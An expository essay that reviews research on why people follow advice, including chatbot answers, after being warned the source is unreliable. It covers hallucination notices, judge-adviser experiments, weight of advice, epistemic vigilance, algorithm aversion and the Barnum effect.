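# Why people trust advice sources they are told are unreliable, and what this means for AI

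## What it means to trust a source one has been warned about

People often follow advice from a source after someone has warned them that it is unreliable. Horoscope readers, audiences of self-declared stage magicians, and users of chatbots that carry a notice about their own errors all do this. For example, a man with a cold asks ChatGPT whether he can take a decongestant with his blood-pressure tablets. The screen displays a notice he has read many times, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." ChatGPT replies in clear, sensible prose that the combination is safe, and he takes the decongestant without asking a pharmacist or opening another page.

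The notice is there because of how such systems produce text. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, builds an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next word. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, it is trained to predict words rather than to tell the truth. A false sentence can be as likely a continuation as a true one, and it sounds just as assured. The result is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* describes as a response that seems "confident and fluent" but is not grounded in verified information.

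In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison reproduced a ChatGPT reply that opened with an apology and stated that, after a double-check, a court case called Varghese v. China Southern Airlines was in the legal databases. The case did not exist, and the model had no access to those databases. Inventions like this keep reaching courts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a public database that listed 1,434 cases by May 2026.

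### Trust, reliance and belief

The action of the man with the cold does not show that he trusted the chatbot. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right or helpful. Reliance is a behaviour, letting the source's advice change one's answer or action. Lee and See made this distinction for automated systems in 2004, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) applies it to AI that explains its outputs. Belief differs from both because it means taking a particular claim to be true, whoever made it.

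Suppose a chatbot tells three neighbours that the corner pharmacy opens on Sundays. Ana trusts the chatbot, but she just walked past the pharmacy and saw its shutters down, so she doesn't believe this answer or act on it. Ben thinks chatbots are very unreliable and has no idea whether the pharmacy is open, but he goes anyway because it is two minutes away and he has no better information. Carla shares Ben's opinion of chatbots. She believes the pharmacy is open because the pharmacist told her so yesterday, but she stays at home because she doesn't need anything.

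Ben is a difficult case for anyone who writes warnings, because his trust is already as low as a warning could make it and he still went. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust", and an interview study of students, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), found examples of it. One student knew that AI "hallucinates and makes mistakes" but used it "way more than I probably should", because nobody was there to judge. Interviews like these show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

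Surveys offer some evidence on whether people rely on sources they distrust, but they do not settle the question. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a global survey, 53 percent of employees trusted AI for work, while 66 percent had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24 percent who did so "rarely". The survey measured trust partly as willingness to rely on AI output, so its trust figure does not fully separate attitude from behaviour. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey from late 2025. Among Americans who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14 percent said that it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. Of all these recent users, a third trusted the information, though only 4 percent trusted it strongly, and about a third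 distrusted it. The published figures do not link the two answers, so everyone who skipped a visit could belong to the third who trusted the information.

Blanchard and colleagues describe further steps between a warning and a change in reliance. The user has to become sceptical of the specific answer, check it, and find the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so when a warning fails in an experiment, it is often impossible to tell at which step it failed.

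Whether people check advice seems to depend heavily on the person. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, a chatbot's answer to each, three of which were wrong, and a button that opened a web search. Some participants checked every time and others never did, and people still relied on wrong answers even though a search was one click away. But the paper describes a tutorial and no warning about the chatbot's accuracy, so the experiment shows how people treat a chatbot that nobody has flagged and cannot show whether they would still rely on it after a warning. The same limit applies to much of the research on wrong advice.

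### Four kinds of warning

Even where researchers did warn people, they told them quite different things.

A *general warning* states that a source can make mistakes, but not how often or where. The ChatGPT notice is an example. An earlier version, which Willison quoted in 2023, mentioned errors about "people, places, or facts", a list that excludes very little. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which users have to look for, is more specific. It advises them to verify quotes, data and references, and cautions that the model can express high confidence in wrong answers.

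A *quantified warning* gives a rate. In August 2025, Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion not primary source* put the error rate of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, at about 10 percent. Experimenters use such statements too. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) told participants that their adviser was 80 percent accurate. Its actual accuracy ranged from 73.4 to 80.5 percent across four tasks, so the statement mostly overstated it a little. Participants working alone averaged between 65.7 and 72.9 percent, so being told that the adviser was wrong one time in five was closer to a recommendation than a warning.

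*Source discrediting* gives people a reason to distrust a source, such as a bias or a faulty method. For example, someone might explain that a language model is trained to produce likely words, whether or not they are true, without saying how often it is wrong. An *item-specific correction* concerns a single piece of advice. For example, someone might point out that a particular answer about decongestants is false, or that the case Varghese does not exist.

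Each of these leaves the man with the cold in a different position. The general warning leaves him to check everything, check nothing, or guess which answers are important enough to check. If he is told that 10 percent of answers are wrong, he can decide whether that is good enough for medicine, but he still doesn't know whether this answer is wrong. Discrediting the source may lower his opinion of chatbots without making the answer in front of him look less sensible. After the correction, he knows what to do about the decongestant, but not whether to trust the answer to his next question. So we can't infer how people would respond to a correction from how they respond to a general warning, or the reverse.

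The results that Blanchard and colleagues collected differ. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which the notice made no difference to how often medical students changed a diagnosis on ChatGPT's advice. In another experiment, discrediting the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had generated. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail, which fall between a general warning and a correction, helped people catch errors in three domains. The tasks and outcomes varied along with the warnings, from diagnosis to belief in misinformation, so the kind of warning may be only part of the reason the results differ.

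### The judge-adviser experiment

To find out whether a warning changed how much people rely on advice, researchers usually measure reliance with a judge-adviser experiment. A participant, the judge, gives a first estimate, sees some advice, and then gives a final estimate.

The design depends on the first estimate. If the man with the cold already thought the decongestant was safe, the chatbot's answer did not change his mind, but his agreement with it would look like reliance to anyone who had not asked him beforehand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them asked for a decision both before and after the advice.

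When the answers are numbers, the *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose the judge guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, the advice is 200, and the judge settles on 130. The weight given to the advice is (130 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.30. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means the judge split the difference, and 1 means the judge adopted the advice. A negative weight means the judge moved away from the advice. Kıyak and colleagues cite 0.30 as the average weight in an earlier meta-analysis of such experiments.

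The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can take extreme values when the two are close. For example, a judge who goes from 100 to 105 after advice of 102 has a weight of 2.5. Researchers therefore cap extreme values, usually at 1, though Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed up to 5 to capture people who became more confident than their adviser.

The mean weight people give to advice can also be misleading. Ten judges who each move 30 percent of the way toward the advice have the same mean weight as three who adopt it outright and seven who ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues found something like the second pattern. Depending on the task, people changed their answers in only 34 to 54.5 percent of cases, and when they did, they used advice labelled as human and advice labelled as AI in much the same way. They therefore model advice-taking as two decisions: whether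 to use the advice at all, and then how far to move. A warning could affect either decision, and the mean weight would not show which.

The weight also doesn't depend on how many sweets are in the jar. The judge who moved from 100 to 130 gave the advice the same weight whether the jar holds 180 sweets, in which case the judge should have moved further, or 90, in which case the judge should have stayed at 100.

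### Misplaced reliance and underuse

Once the truth comes in, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Well-placed reliance | Misplaced reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underuse | Well-placed rejection |

With numerical advice the two errors come in degrees: a judge can give advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, or less.

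The table still counts coincidences as reliance, because a person who would have given the chatbot's answer anyway is counted in the top row. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter method that uses only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both. It measures how often people with a wrong first answer switch to the right advice, and how often people with a right first answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

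Anyone who tests a warning has to measure both misplaced reliance, which is accepting wrong answers, and underuse, which is rejecting right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its user, working alone, would get half of them right, whether or not the chatbot does. If she accepts everything, she ends with 80 right answers and 20 cases of misplaced reliance. If an alarming warning leads her to reject half of its answers, right and wrong alike, misplaced reliance falls to 10, but she also rejects 40 right answers. Her score drops to 65, with 40 right answers from the chatbot and 25 of her own. A better warning might lead her to reject only ten of the chatbot's wrong answers. Misplaced reliance would again fall to 10, but underuse would stay at zero and her score would rise to 85.

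An experimenter who counted only the wrong answers she accepted would rate the two warnings equal. Current research still has this problem. Raees and Papangelis chose their 22 studies because they measured appropriate reliance. Even among these, 13 reported a separate measure of misplaced reliance and only 8 reported one of underuse, though about ten used the paired rates, which cover both.

None of these measures explains why the man with the cold took the decongestant. One possible explanation is that following a flawed source can be reasonable. The others are that vague and flattering statements feel personal (the Barnum effect), that people believe a trick even after the performer has told them it is one, that fluent, repeated or confident wording persuades, that people defer to experts and machines, that some answers are hard to set aside once seen, and that information keeps influencing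 people after a warning.

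## When it is reasonable to follow a source called unreliable

Following a source after being warned about it can be a good decision. The argument rests on three premises. A source that is often wrong may still be right more often than the person consulting it. A general warning attached to every answer does not help that person tell good answers from bad ones. And someone who has seen a chatbot give mostly correct answers has better evidence about its reliability than a standard notice provides. If these premises hold, much of what looks like gullibility is a sensible use of imperfect advice. But each premise holds only under certain conditions, which the man with the cold may not have met.

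### A flawed source can beat a guess

Suppose a user picks A on a question with four options, and a chatbot picks B. The user gets 30 percent of such questions right. Assume that each option was equally likely to be correct before either answered, that the user and the chatbot err independently, and that their errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Let *p* be the user's accuracy and *q* the chatbot's.

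If A is right, then the user chose correctly, which has probability *p*, and the chatbot landed on one particular wrong option out of three, which has probability (1 − *q*)/3. If B is right, it was the user who landed on a particular wrong option. If C or D is right, both of them did. The relative weights are therefore:

$$A:\; p\cdot\frac{1-q}{3} \qquad B:\; \frac{1-p}{3}\cdot q \qquad C \text{ and } D:\; \frac{1-p}{3}\cdot\frac{1-q}{3} \text{ each}$$

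For a chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time, the weights are 0.04 for A, 0.14 for B and about 0.031 each for C and D. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of about 58 percent for B and about 17 percent for A. The same calculation for less accurate chatbots gives the other rows.

| Chatbot's accuracy | A (user's pick) | B (chatbot's pick) | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
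| 60% | 17% | 58% | 13% |
| 35% | 26% | 33% | 20% |
| 25% | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 36% | 9% | 28% |

B beats A whenever *q*(1 − *p*) > *p*(1 − *q*), or simply *q* > *p*. The user should therefore prefer the chatbot's answer if the chatbot is more accurate than the user, even if its accuracy is low. At 35 percent, the chatbot is wrong about two times in three and B is probably wrong, but B is still the best choice. At 25 percent, the chatbot does no better than chance, so its pick carries no information. Below that, its choice of B is a reason to avoid B. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would be true in every row.

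However, the user may not know how accurate she or the chatbot is on the question at hand. Someone who gets 30 percent of pharmacology questions right may get nearly every question about her own tablets right, in which case she should keep her answer. The result also depends on how the chatbot's errors are distributed. If B is a popular misconception that the chatbot chooses whenever it is wrong, a chatbot with 60 percent accuracy makes B only about 1.2 times as likely as A, instead of 3.5 times. Finally, the rule only ranks the four options. A probability of 58 percent makes B the best answer available, but few people would take a medicine on those odds if they could ask a pharmacist.

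Advice on a numerical estimate can help even when the adviser is less accurate than the person receiving it. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's guess at each, and paid them for accurate final answers. In the paper's sample question, the student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser guesses 1830. It opened in 1869, so one guess is 36 years late and the other 39 years early, and their midpoint is less than two years off. Across the whole experiment, advice reduced the average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. The better-informed half of the students started with an average error of 46.3 years, slightly smaller than their advisers' 49.6, and advice still reduced it to 38.9.

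Imperfect AI advice can help in the same way. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks, advice labelled as AI raised accuracy by 3.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

### A notice on every answer

The ChatGPT notice appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is right. Suppose 90 percent of a chatbot's answers are right, which puts the odds for any one answer at 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the probability of seeing the notice beside a right answer, divided by the probability of seeing it beside a wrong one. The two probabilities are equal, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

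If the notice instead appeared selectively, on half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, an answer with it would have a 64 percent chance of being right (odds of 1.8 to 1), and an answer without it would have a 94 percent chance.

But a general warning can be useful even if it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. It informs anyone who assumed that the chatbot never errs, at least the first time they read it. A warning such as "Check important info" can also lead people to decide which answers to check by what is at stake. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and a call to a pharmacist who would catch the error takes two minutes. The call is worth making whenever a wrong answer would be worse than losing twenty minutes. A dangerous rise in blood pressure is far worse than that, so the man with the cold should have called, even though the chatbot was probably right.

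A warning might also prompt people to use what they already know. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated advice by adding a fixed number of years to, or subtracting it from, each student's own estimate. Half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Students were not told which was which, but they gave somewhat more weight to the advice that pointed towards the truth. If people can tell good advice from bad to that extent, a reminder to do so could help them.

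### Experience against boilerplate

A company can display the same warning about mistakes whether its chatbot is wrong once in three answers or once in a hundred. ChatGPT had such a warning in 2023 and still has one, although its models have become far more accurate. A user who has checked fifty answers and found two errors knows roughly how often the chatbot is wrong, which the warning doesn't show.

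Her experience is only as reliable as her checking, though. A chatbot that errs one time in ten has a 12 percent chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row. If she notices only one error in five, that chatbot will seem to her to be wrong only 2 percent of the time. A good record on recipes and emails is also weak evidence of its accuracy on drug interactions.

Yaniv and Kleinberger found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser and then revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This would protect chatbot users from overconfidence only when they notice the chatbot's errors.

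Experience can also mislead people who pay close attention to it. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that an AI model was 85 percent accurate, and its accuracy in the practice trials matched that figure. In the main task, its accuracy was only around 60 percent. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who didn't, and the experimenters attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins objects that following the model was reasonable given its stated accuracy and the workers' matching experience. This is a good defence of the workers, but their experience was still a poor guide to the main task because the practice trials did not resemble it.

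Collins points out that, in the same results, every condition that made workers less likely to follow the model's wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow its right ones, and overall performance hardly changed.

### People usually take too little advice

Judge-adviser experiments mostly find that people give advice too little weight, which is evidence against general gullibility. If a person's own estimate and the advice are independent and equally good, the advice should get a weight of 0.5. Yaniv's students gave it 0.27, while the best weight, which Yaniv calculated afterwards from the true dates, averaged 0.44.

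Yaniv and Kleinberger call this tendency *egocentric discounting* and say it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022), Bailey, Leon and colleagues pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. They note that earlier reviews, including Bonaccio and Dalal's *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006), agree that discounting generally makes people less accurate than they could be. But the loss can be small. If Yaniv's students had given every piece of advice 0.17 more weight, their final errors would have shrunk by only another 3 to 6 percent.

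These averages cover all kinds of adviser, but the most relevant here are those whom the experimenters described unfavourably. Bailey and colleagues found a weight of 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested high quality, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.32 for descriptions that suggested low quality, such as "novice". An unflattering description therefore reduces reliance, but advisers described as low quality keep two-thirds of the influence of those described as high quality. The gap between low and neutral is small, and the paper reports it as significant in one analysis but treats the two as equal in its discussion.

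Whether 0.32 is too much depends on how bad the novices were. For two unbiased, independent estimates, the best weight is

$$\text{best weight} = \frac{\text{(judge's typical error)}^2}{\text{(judge's typical error)}^2 + \text{(adviser's typical error)}^2}$$

A weight of 0.32 is about right if the adviser's typical error is one and a half times the judge's, but too high if it is twice the judge's, where the right weight is 0.20. Participants can't tell from the word "novice" which of these to expect, so the meta-analysis can't show whether people rely too much on advisers they have reason to doubt.

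These results may also be hard to apply to chatbots, because people seem to discount advice only when they already have an opinion. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which people who had formed no opinion before they saw the advice weighed it with little bias. In judge-adviser experiments, everyone has to commit to an estimate first, whereas people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet. These users may lack the caution seen in the experiments.

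### Epistemic vigilance

Discounting fits a broader theory in *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Communication would not have lasted if listeners believed everything, because speakers often gain by deceiving them. Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but keep half an eye on where everyone is going, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

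The theory has to account for a well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, which suggested that people believe first and doubt later. Participants read sentences that supposedly taught them Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. If the experimenters distracted them when that word appeared, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to the participants whether a Monishna is a star, so they had no reason to make an effort. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

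Trouche and colleagues tested why people discount advice. They asked online participants to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, and later showed them their answers next to another person's. For one country, they secretly presented the participant's own answer as the other person's, and an arbitrary number as the participant's. About three-quarters of participants did not report noticing. These participants favoured the number they believed was their own, though they had never had any reasons for it. This counts against the explanation that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Trouche and colleagues propose instead that people favour their own view by default because other people's interests rarely match theirs. The experiment is consistent with this proposal but does not test whether the habit evolved for that reason.

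*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants would earn more in the experiment by taking more advice, but that they also live in a world where too much trust can have very bad results. Their caution about advice could therefore serve them well outside the experiment.

In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Hugo Mercier (2021), a co-author of both papers, makes the most direct case that people are not gullible. He argues that they evaluate messages carefully and tend to reject those that clash with what they already believe. In his view, good arguments and trustworthy sources can overcome this resistance, but people still reject true messages more often than they accept false ones. They accept false claims mainly when the claims fit their intuitions. This fits the man with the cold quite well, since nothing he knew clashed with the chatbot's answer.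 People can also stop being vigilant altogether. *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community of believers who do not welcome dissent, and examines how normally careful people come to abandon their caution.

Some evidence suggests that people's vigilance works on AI. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India. In cases with little ambiguity, the odds that a worker trusted correct advice were 3.9 times the odds for incorrect advice, though the margin of error was wide (1.7 to 9.1). In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), going from the least to the most competent chatbot raised trust about four times as much as going from the coldest to the warmest. People were responding mainly to apparent competence, which ought to affect trust, although a chatbot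 can seem competent and be wrong.

Other papers are less optimistic. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that vigilance is much less effective with language models because users cannot see how they work. People also use expressions of doubt fairly consistently, but language models probably do not, so a "probably" from a chatbot is harder to interpret. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites findings that vigilant users can detect hallucinations and incoherence, but that fluent answers often make them less vigilant. Sperber and colleagues regard deception as the main danger that vigilance guards against. This may be a further difficulty, because someone who looks for a motive to deceive will not find one when a chatbot invents a court case.

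### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two findings about machine advice seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for relying less on an algorithm than on a person. They had found that people who watched a forecasting model make errors tended to avoid it, even when it still outperformed a human forecaster. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported *algorithm appreciation*, which is giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

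In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised February 2026), Fu and Hanaki review this literature and conclude that aversion to algorithms depends on the task, how people perceive the algorithm, and how much control they have, rather than being a fixed bias. For example, it is stronger for subjective tasks than for objective ones.

Vodrahalli and colleagues' results fit that conclusion. Their participants received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human, and the advice was identical under both labels. They acted more often on advice with the AI label when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes, and in each of these tasks between 62 and 67 percent thought an AI would do better than the average person. For spotting sarcasm, 80 percent thought the average person would do better, and participants acted more often on advice with the human label.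 So people seem to roughly follow the rule from the four-option example, preferring the source they believe is more accurate. The rule helps them only if that belief is correct. In Fu and Hanaki's own experiment, students estimating how much of a news article a human had written relied more on ChatGPT than on other students, but their estimates improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

Collins argues that the usual mistake with algorithms is using them too little, and cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies. It found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, except on creative tasks. This supports Collins where the AI was better, because people must have overruled it when they shouldn't have. Where the person was better, the same result would mean that people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have.

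### What would show misplaced reliance

Someone who follows a source's wrong answer after a general warning about that source has not necessarily judged badly, since she may have got many right answers by following it.

Advice can influence people even when they know it is worthless, such as a number from a spun wheel. Such advice deserves no weight, so shifting an estimate towards it at all is an error, however poor the estimate was.

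The other is reliance that does not fall as stated accuracy falls. In the four-option example, a user who hears that the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time should switch to B, and one who hears 20 percent should stay with A. If users switch equally often in both cases, they are ignoring the figure. To show this, an experimenter has to make sure participants understand and believe the figure. The adviser should also be new to them, because someone who has already seen a chatbot do well has a reason to doubt a low figure.

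## Vague and flattering statements that feel personal

People can find a description of their character remarkably accurate even though almost anyone else would find it just as accurate of themselves. Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to have something for everybody. It is the standard explanation for why horoscopes and psychics impress people, and some critics think it also explains why chatbots do.

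### Forer's classroom experiment

The best-known demonstration is in the psychologist Bertram Forer's 1949 paper *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. Forer had told his introductory psychology class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a personality test that covers hobbies, reading, and secret hopes and ambitions. The students asked to take it, and all 39 filled in the form. A week later, Forer gave each of them a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. The sketches were identical, but nobody noticed. The class had a quiz that day, so Forer could seat the students two seats apart without making them suspicious.

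The sketch had 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book sold at newsstands. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", "Security is one of your major goals in life" and "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic". Another described the students as sociable at some times and reserved at others.

Forer asked the students to rate the sketch from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average rating was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. They also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of them on average. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that their aspirations were unrealistic.

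The students also rated the test, and 38 gave it a 4 or a 5. Those who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but the number they accepted had no significant relation to their rating of the test. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that once enough of the sketch seemed right, students approved of the test as a whole and disregarded their own objections.

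He then asked who thought the test had done a good job, and nearly every hand went up. He read out the first statement and asked who had something similar on their sketch. All the hands went up again, and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies so they could try the trick on their friends.

Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students who were present to write down their ratings from memory. Of the 16 who had rated the sketch a perfect 5, half remembered a lower rating, and no student remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. But by then they had also learned that the sketch was a trick, and they may have inferred their earlier ratings from their new opinion of it. He never asked them to rate the sketch again, so the experiment does not show how accurate they found it once they knew.

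The effect is easy to reproduce. Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin gave a fake online test to 2,269 psychology undergraduates in five successive year groups, before their first course on psychological measurement. In one part, students rated life dreams such as "Live forever" and "Win the lottery", according to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports that 85 percent rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 percent were willing to use it as future psychologists. The test's average rating was 3.59 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the test in Forer's class. However, these students had heard that the test was "validated" and "state-of-the-art", not that it was unreliable.

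### Why the statements work

Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research up to that time, argue that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit them, rather than out of gullibility. Most people are critical of themselves sometimes, so they accept being told this, but they would reject "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey".

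The wording makes these statements very likely to fit. A statement that someone has "a tendency" to do something, or does it "at times", is true even if they do it only now and then. A statement with two sides, such as the one about being sociable and reserved, covers people at both ends of a scale and everyone in between. Vague wording also leaves the reader to supply the details. A student who reads that she sometimes doubts her decisions may think of the degree she nearly didn't choose, and that memory makes the sentence seem specific and personal. SciTechDaily's *The Barnum Effect* (2022) explains that people can find evidence of a common trait more easily in their own lives than in other people's, because they know more about themselves.

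Flattery also helps a description feel personal, though its effect is hard to separate from that of accuracy. When researchers make a description less favourable, they usually also make it true of fewer people, so either change could explain a lower rating. Farley-Icard (2007), in *Factors that influence the Barnum Effect*, tried to separate the two effects by collecting different kinds of statements. One kind was the "rare virtue", a trait that people admire but few claim to have, but none of the 185 statements qualified. People seem to claim almost every admirable trait, which makes it easy to write a flattering description that nearly everyone will accept. Farley-Icard also found ten common faults that people readily admitted to, and reports made up of those faults received lower ratings than reports made up of Barnum statements. Favourable content therefore seems to affect ratings even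 when people would agree with the unfavourable content.

The students who marked Forer's statements as true may have been right about nearly all of them, but they were wrong to conclude that the test worked. Suppose a student is unsure whether the test is genuine or worthless. If a worthless test describes everyone as self-critical, 38 of 39 students will agree with the description. At best, all 39 would agree with a genuine test's description. By Bayes' rule, her agreement should multiply her odds that the test is genuine by at most 39/38, or about 1.03. If a statement that fitted her were true of only one person in a hundred, it could multiply the odds by as much as 100.

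Forer had met a nightclub graphologist, who claimed to read character from handwriting and offered his clients' agreement as proof. Clients would have agreed with statements like these whether or not handwriting reveals anything.

People can notice that a description is generic if someone asks them. In a 1977 experiment by Greene, which Dickson and Kelly describe, students rated a general description as accurate but did not think it described them as unique individuals, and they realised it would fit their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene later compared Barnum feedback with real results from an established personality test, and students found the Barnum feedback more accurate but less individual. But in other experiments, people rated "their" description as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly conclude that people can tell accuracy from uniqueness when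 a researcher asks about both, but that it is unclear whether they do so otherwise.

### What makes people more likely to accept them

People rate a text more highly when they believe it is about them in particular, and this is one of the best-supported effects. In most of the experiments that Dickson and Kelly reviewed, people gave a general description higher ratings if they were told it was specifically for them than if they were told it was generally true of people. Two experiments found no significant difference. Farley-Icard also found a large effect of personalization, somewhat larger than the effect of favourable content.

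SciTechDaily describes a 1974 experiment by C. R. Snyder in which supposed astrologers gave volunteers the same horoscope regardless of how much birth information they had provided. Volunteers who provided none rated its accuracy at 3.24 on average, compared with 3.76 for those who gave the month and 4.38 for those who gave the full date. People apparently thought better of the horoscope because they had supplied information for it.

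The evidence that people accept favourable descriptions more readily is about as strong. Dickson and Kelly found only one study in which people accepted favourable and unfavourable descriptions equally, and that study relied on judges to infer acceptance from students' comments. When later researchers asked students for ratings directly, the favourable descriptions were rated higher.

The supposed method seems to matter less. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976), in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations*, told people that the same description came from astrology, handwriting analysis or psychological testing, and found no difference in acceptance. People's faith in the method and in the skill of whoever had used it also rose after they read the description, for astrology as well as psychology.

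The assessor's prestige makes little difference either, at least for favourable descriptions. When students with no training gave friends a personality test and then a Barnum description, the friends rated it at 4.05 on average, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment when the assessor was a psychologist. But people accept unfavourable descriptions more readily from someone of high status. A computer does not seem to have the same effect. In a 1984 experiment, Baillargeon and Danis expected people to accept unfavourable feedback more readily from a computer printout than in handwriting, but they found no evidence of this.

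Training in psychology may make people less likely to accept Barnum descriptions, but the results are mixed. In one study, advanced psychology students gave the descriptions lower ratings than beginners did. In another, personnel managers accepted them as readily as college students did.

### After people learn that the text is generic

None of this shows that people keep believing after a warning, because most of these experiments depended on deception. Forer's students thought a psychologist had studied their answers, and they had received none of the four kinds of warning.

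Two small experiments in Dickson and Kelly's review come closer to testing whether people trust a source they are told is unreliable. In 1967, Lattal and Lattal told students that a drawing test was either valid or invalid, then gave them a description supposedly based on it. In 1977, Collins, Dmitruk and Ranney presented descriptions as the result of either a valid personality test or a satirical one.

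| What students believed about the test | Average rating if valid | Average rating if not |
|---|---|---|
| Valid or invalid | 4.29 (24 students) | 3.55 (27 students) |
| Valid or satirical | 4.06 (16 students) | 3.84 (13 students) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few students the experiments could easily have missed a real effect. The gap of 0.74 in the first row is larger than many effects that psychologists take seriously. Lattal and Lattal also did not check whether students believed that the test was invalid. Such a warning may therefore make a difference, but the results suggest that students still find the description fairly accurate after hearing that the test behind it is worthless.

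Rating such a statement as accurate need not be an error, because a statement that is true of nearly everyone remains true when it comes from a joke test. Accuracy ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether a warning has worked. It would be better to ask whether people still trust the test, and whether they would rely on it for a decision where the right answer differs from person to person, such as choosing a career. The two experiments did not settle these questions.

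There is clearer support for warning readers that the text is generic. Participants usually gave a description lower ratings when experimenters told them it was generally true of people, which is in effect the same warning. It corrects readers' main mistake, which is believing that the text is specific to them.

Unlike Forer's students, horoscope readers know that the text is meant for everyone born under the same sign. Some believe in astrology and would not accept that it is worthless. Others read horoscopes for fun, and can enjoy finding a sentence that fits without trusting the author or believing any prediction. When someone says a horoscope fits them, an observer cannot tell from that alone which kind of reader they are.

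*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) cites a survey of more than 2,000 people in the United States in which about a third of Millennials and a quarter of Gen Z said they had made financial decisions based on their horoscope. These people relied on astrology, but the figures do not show how many of them trusted it or how much money was at stake.

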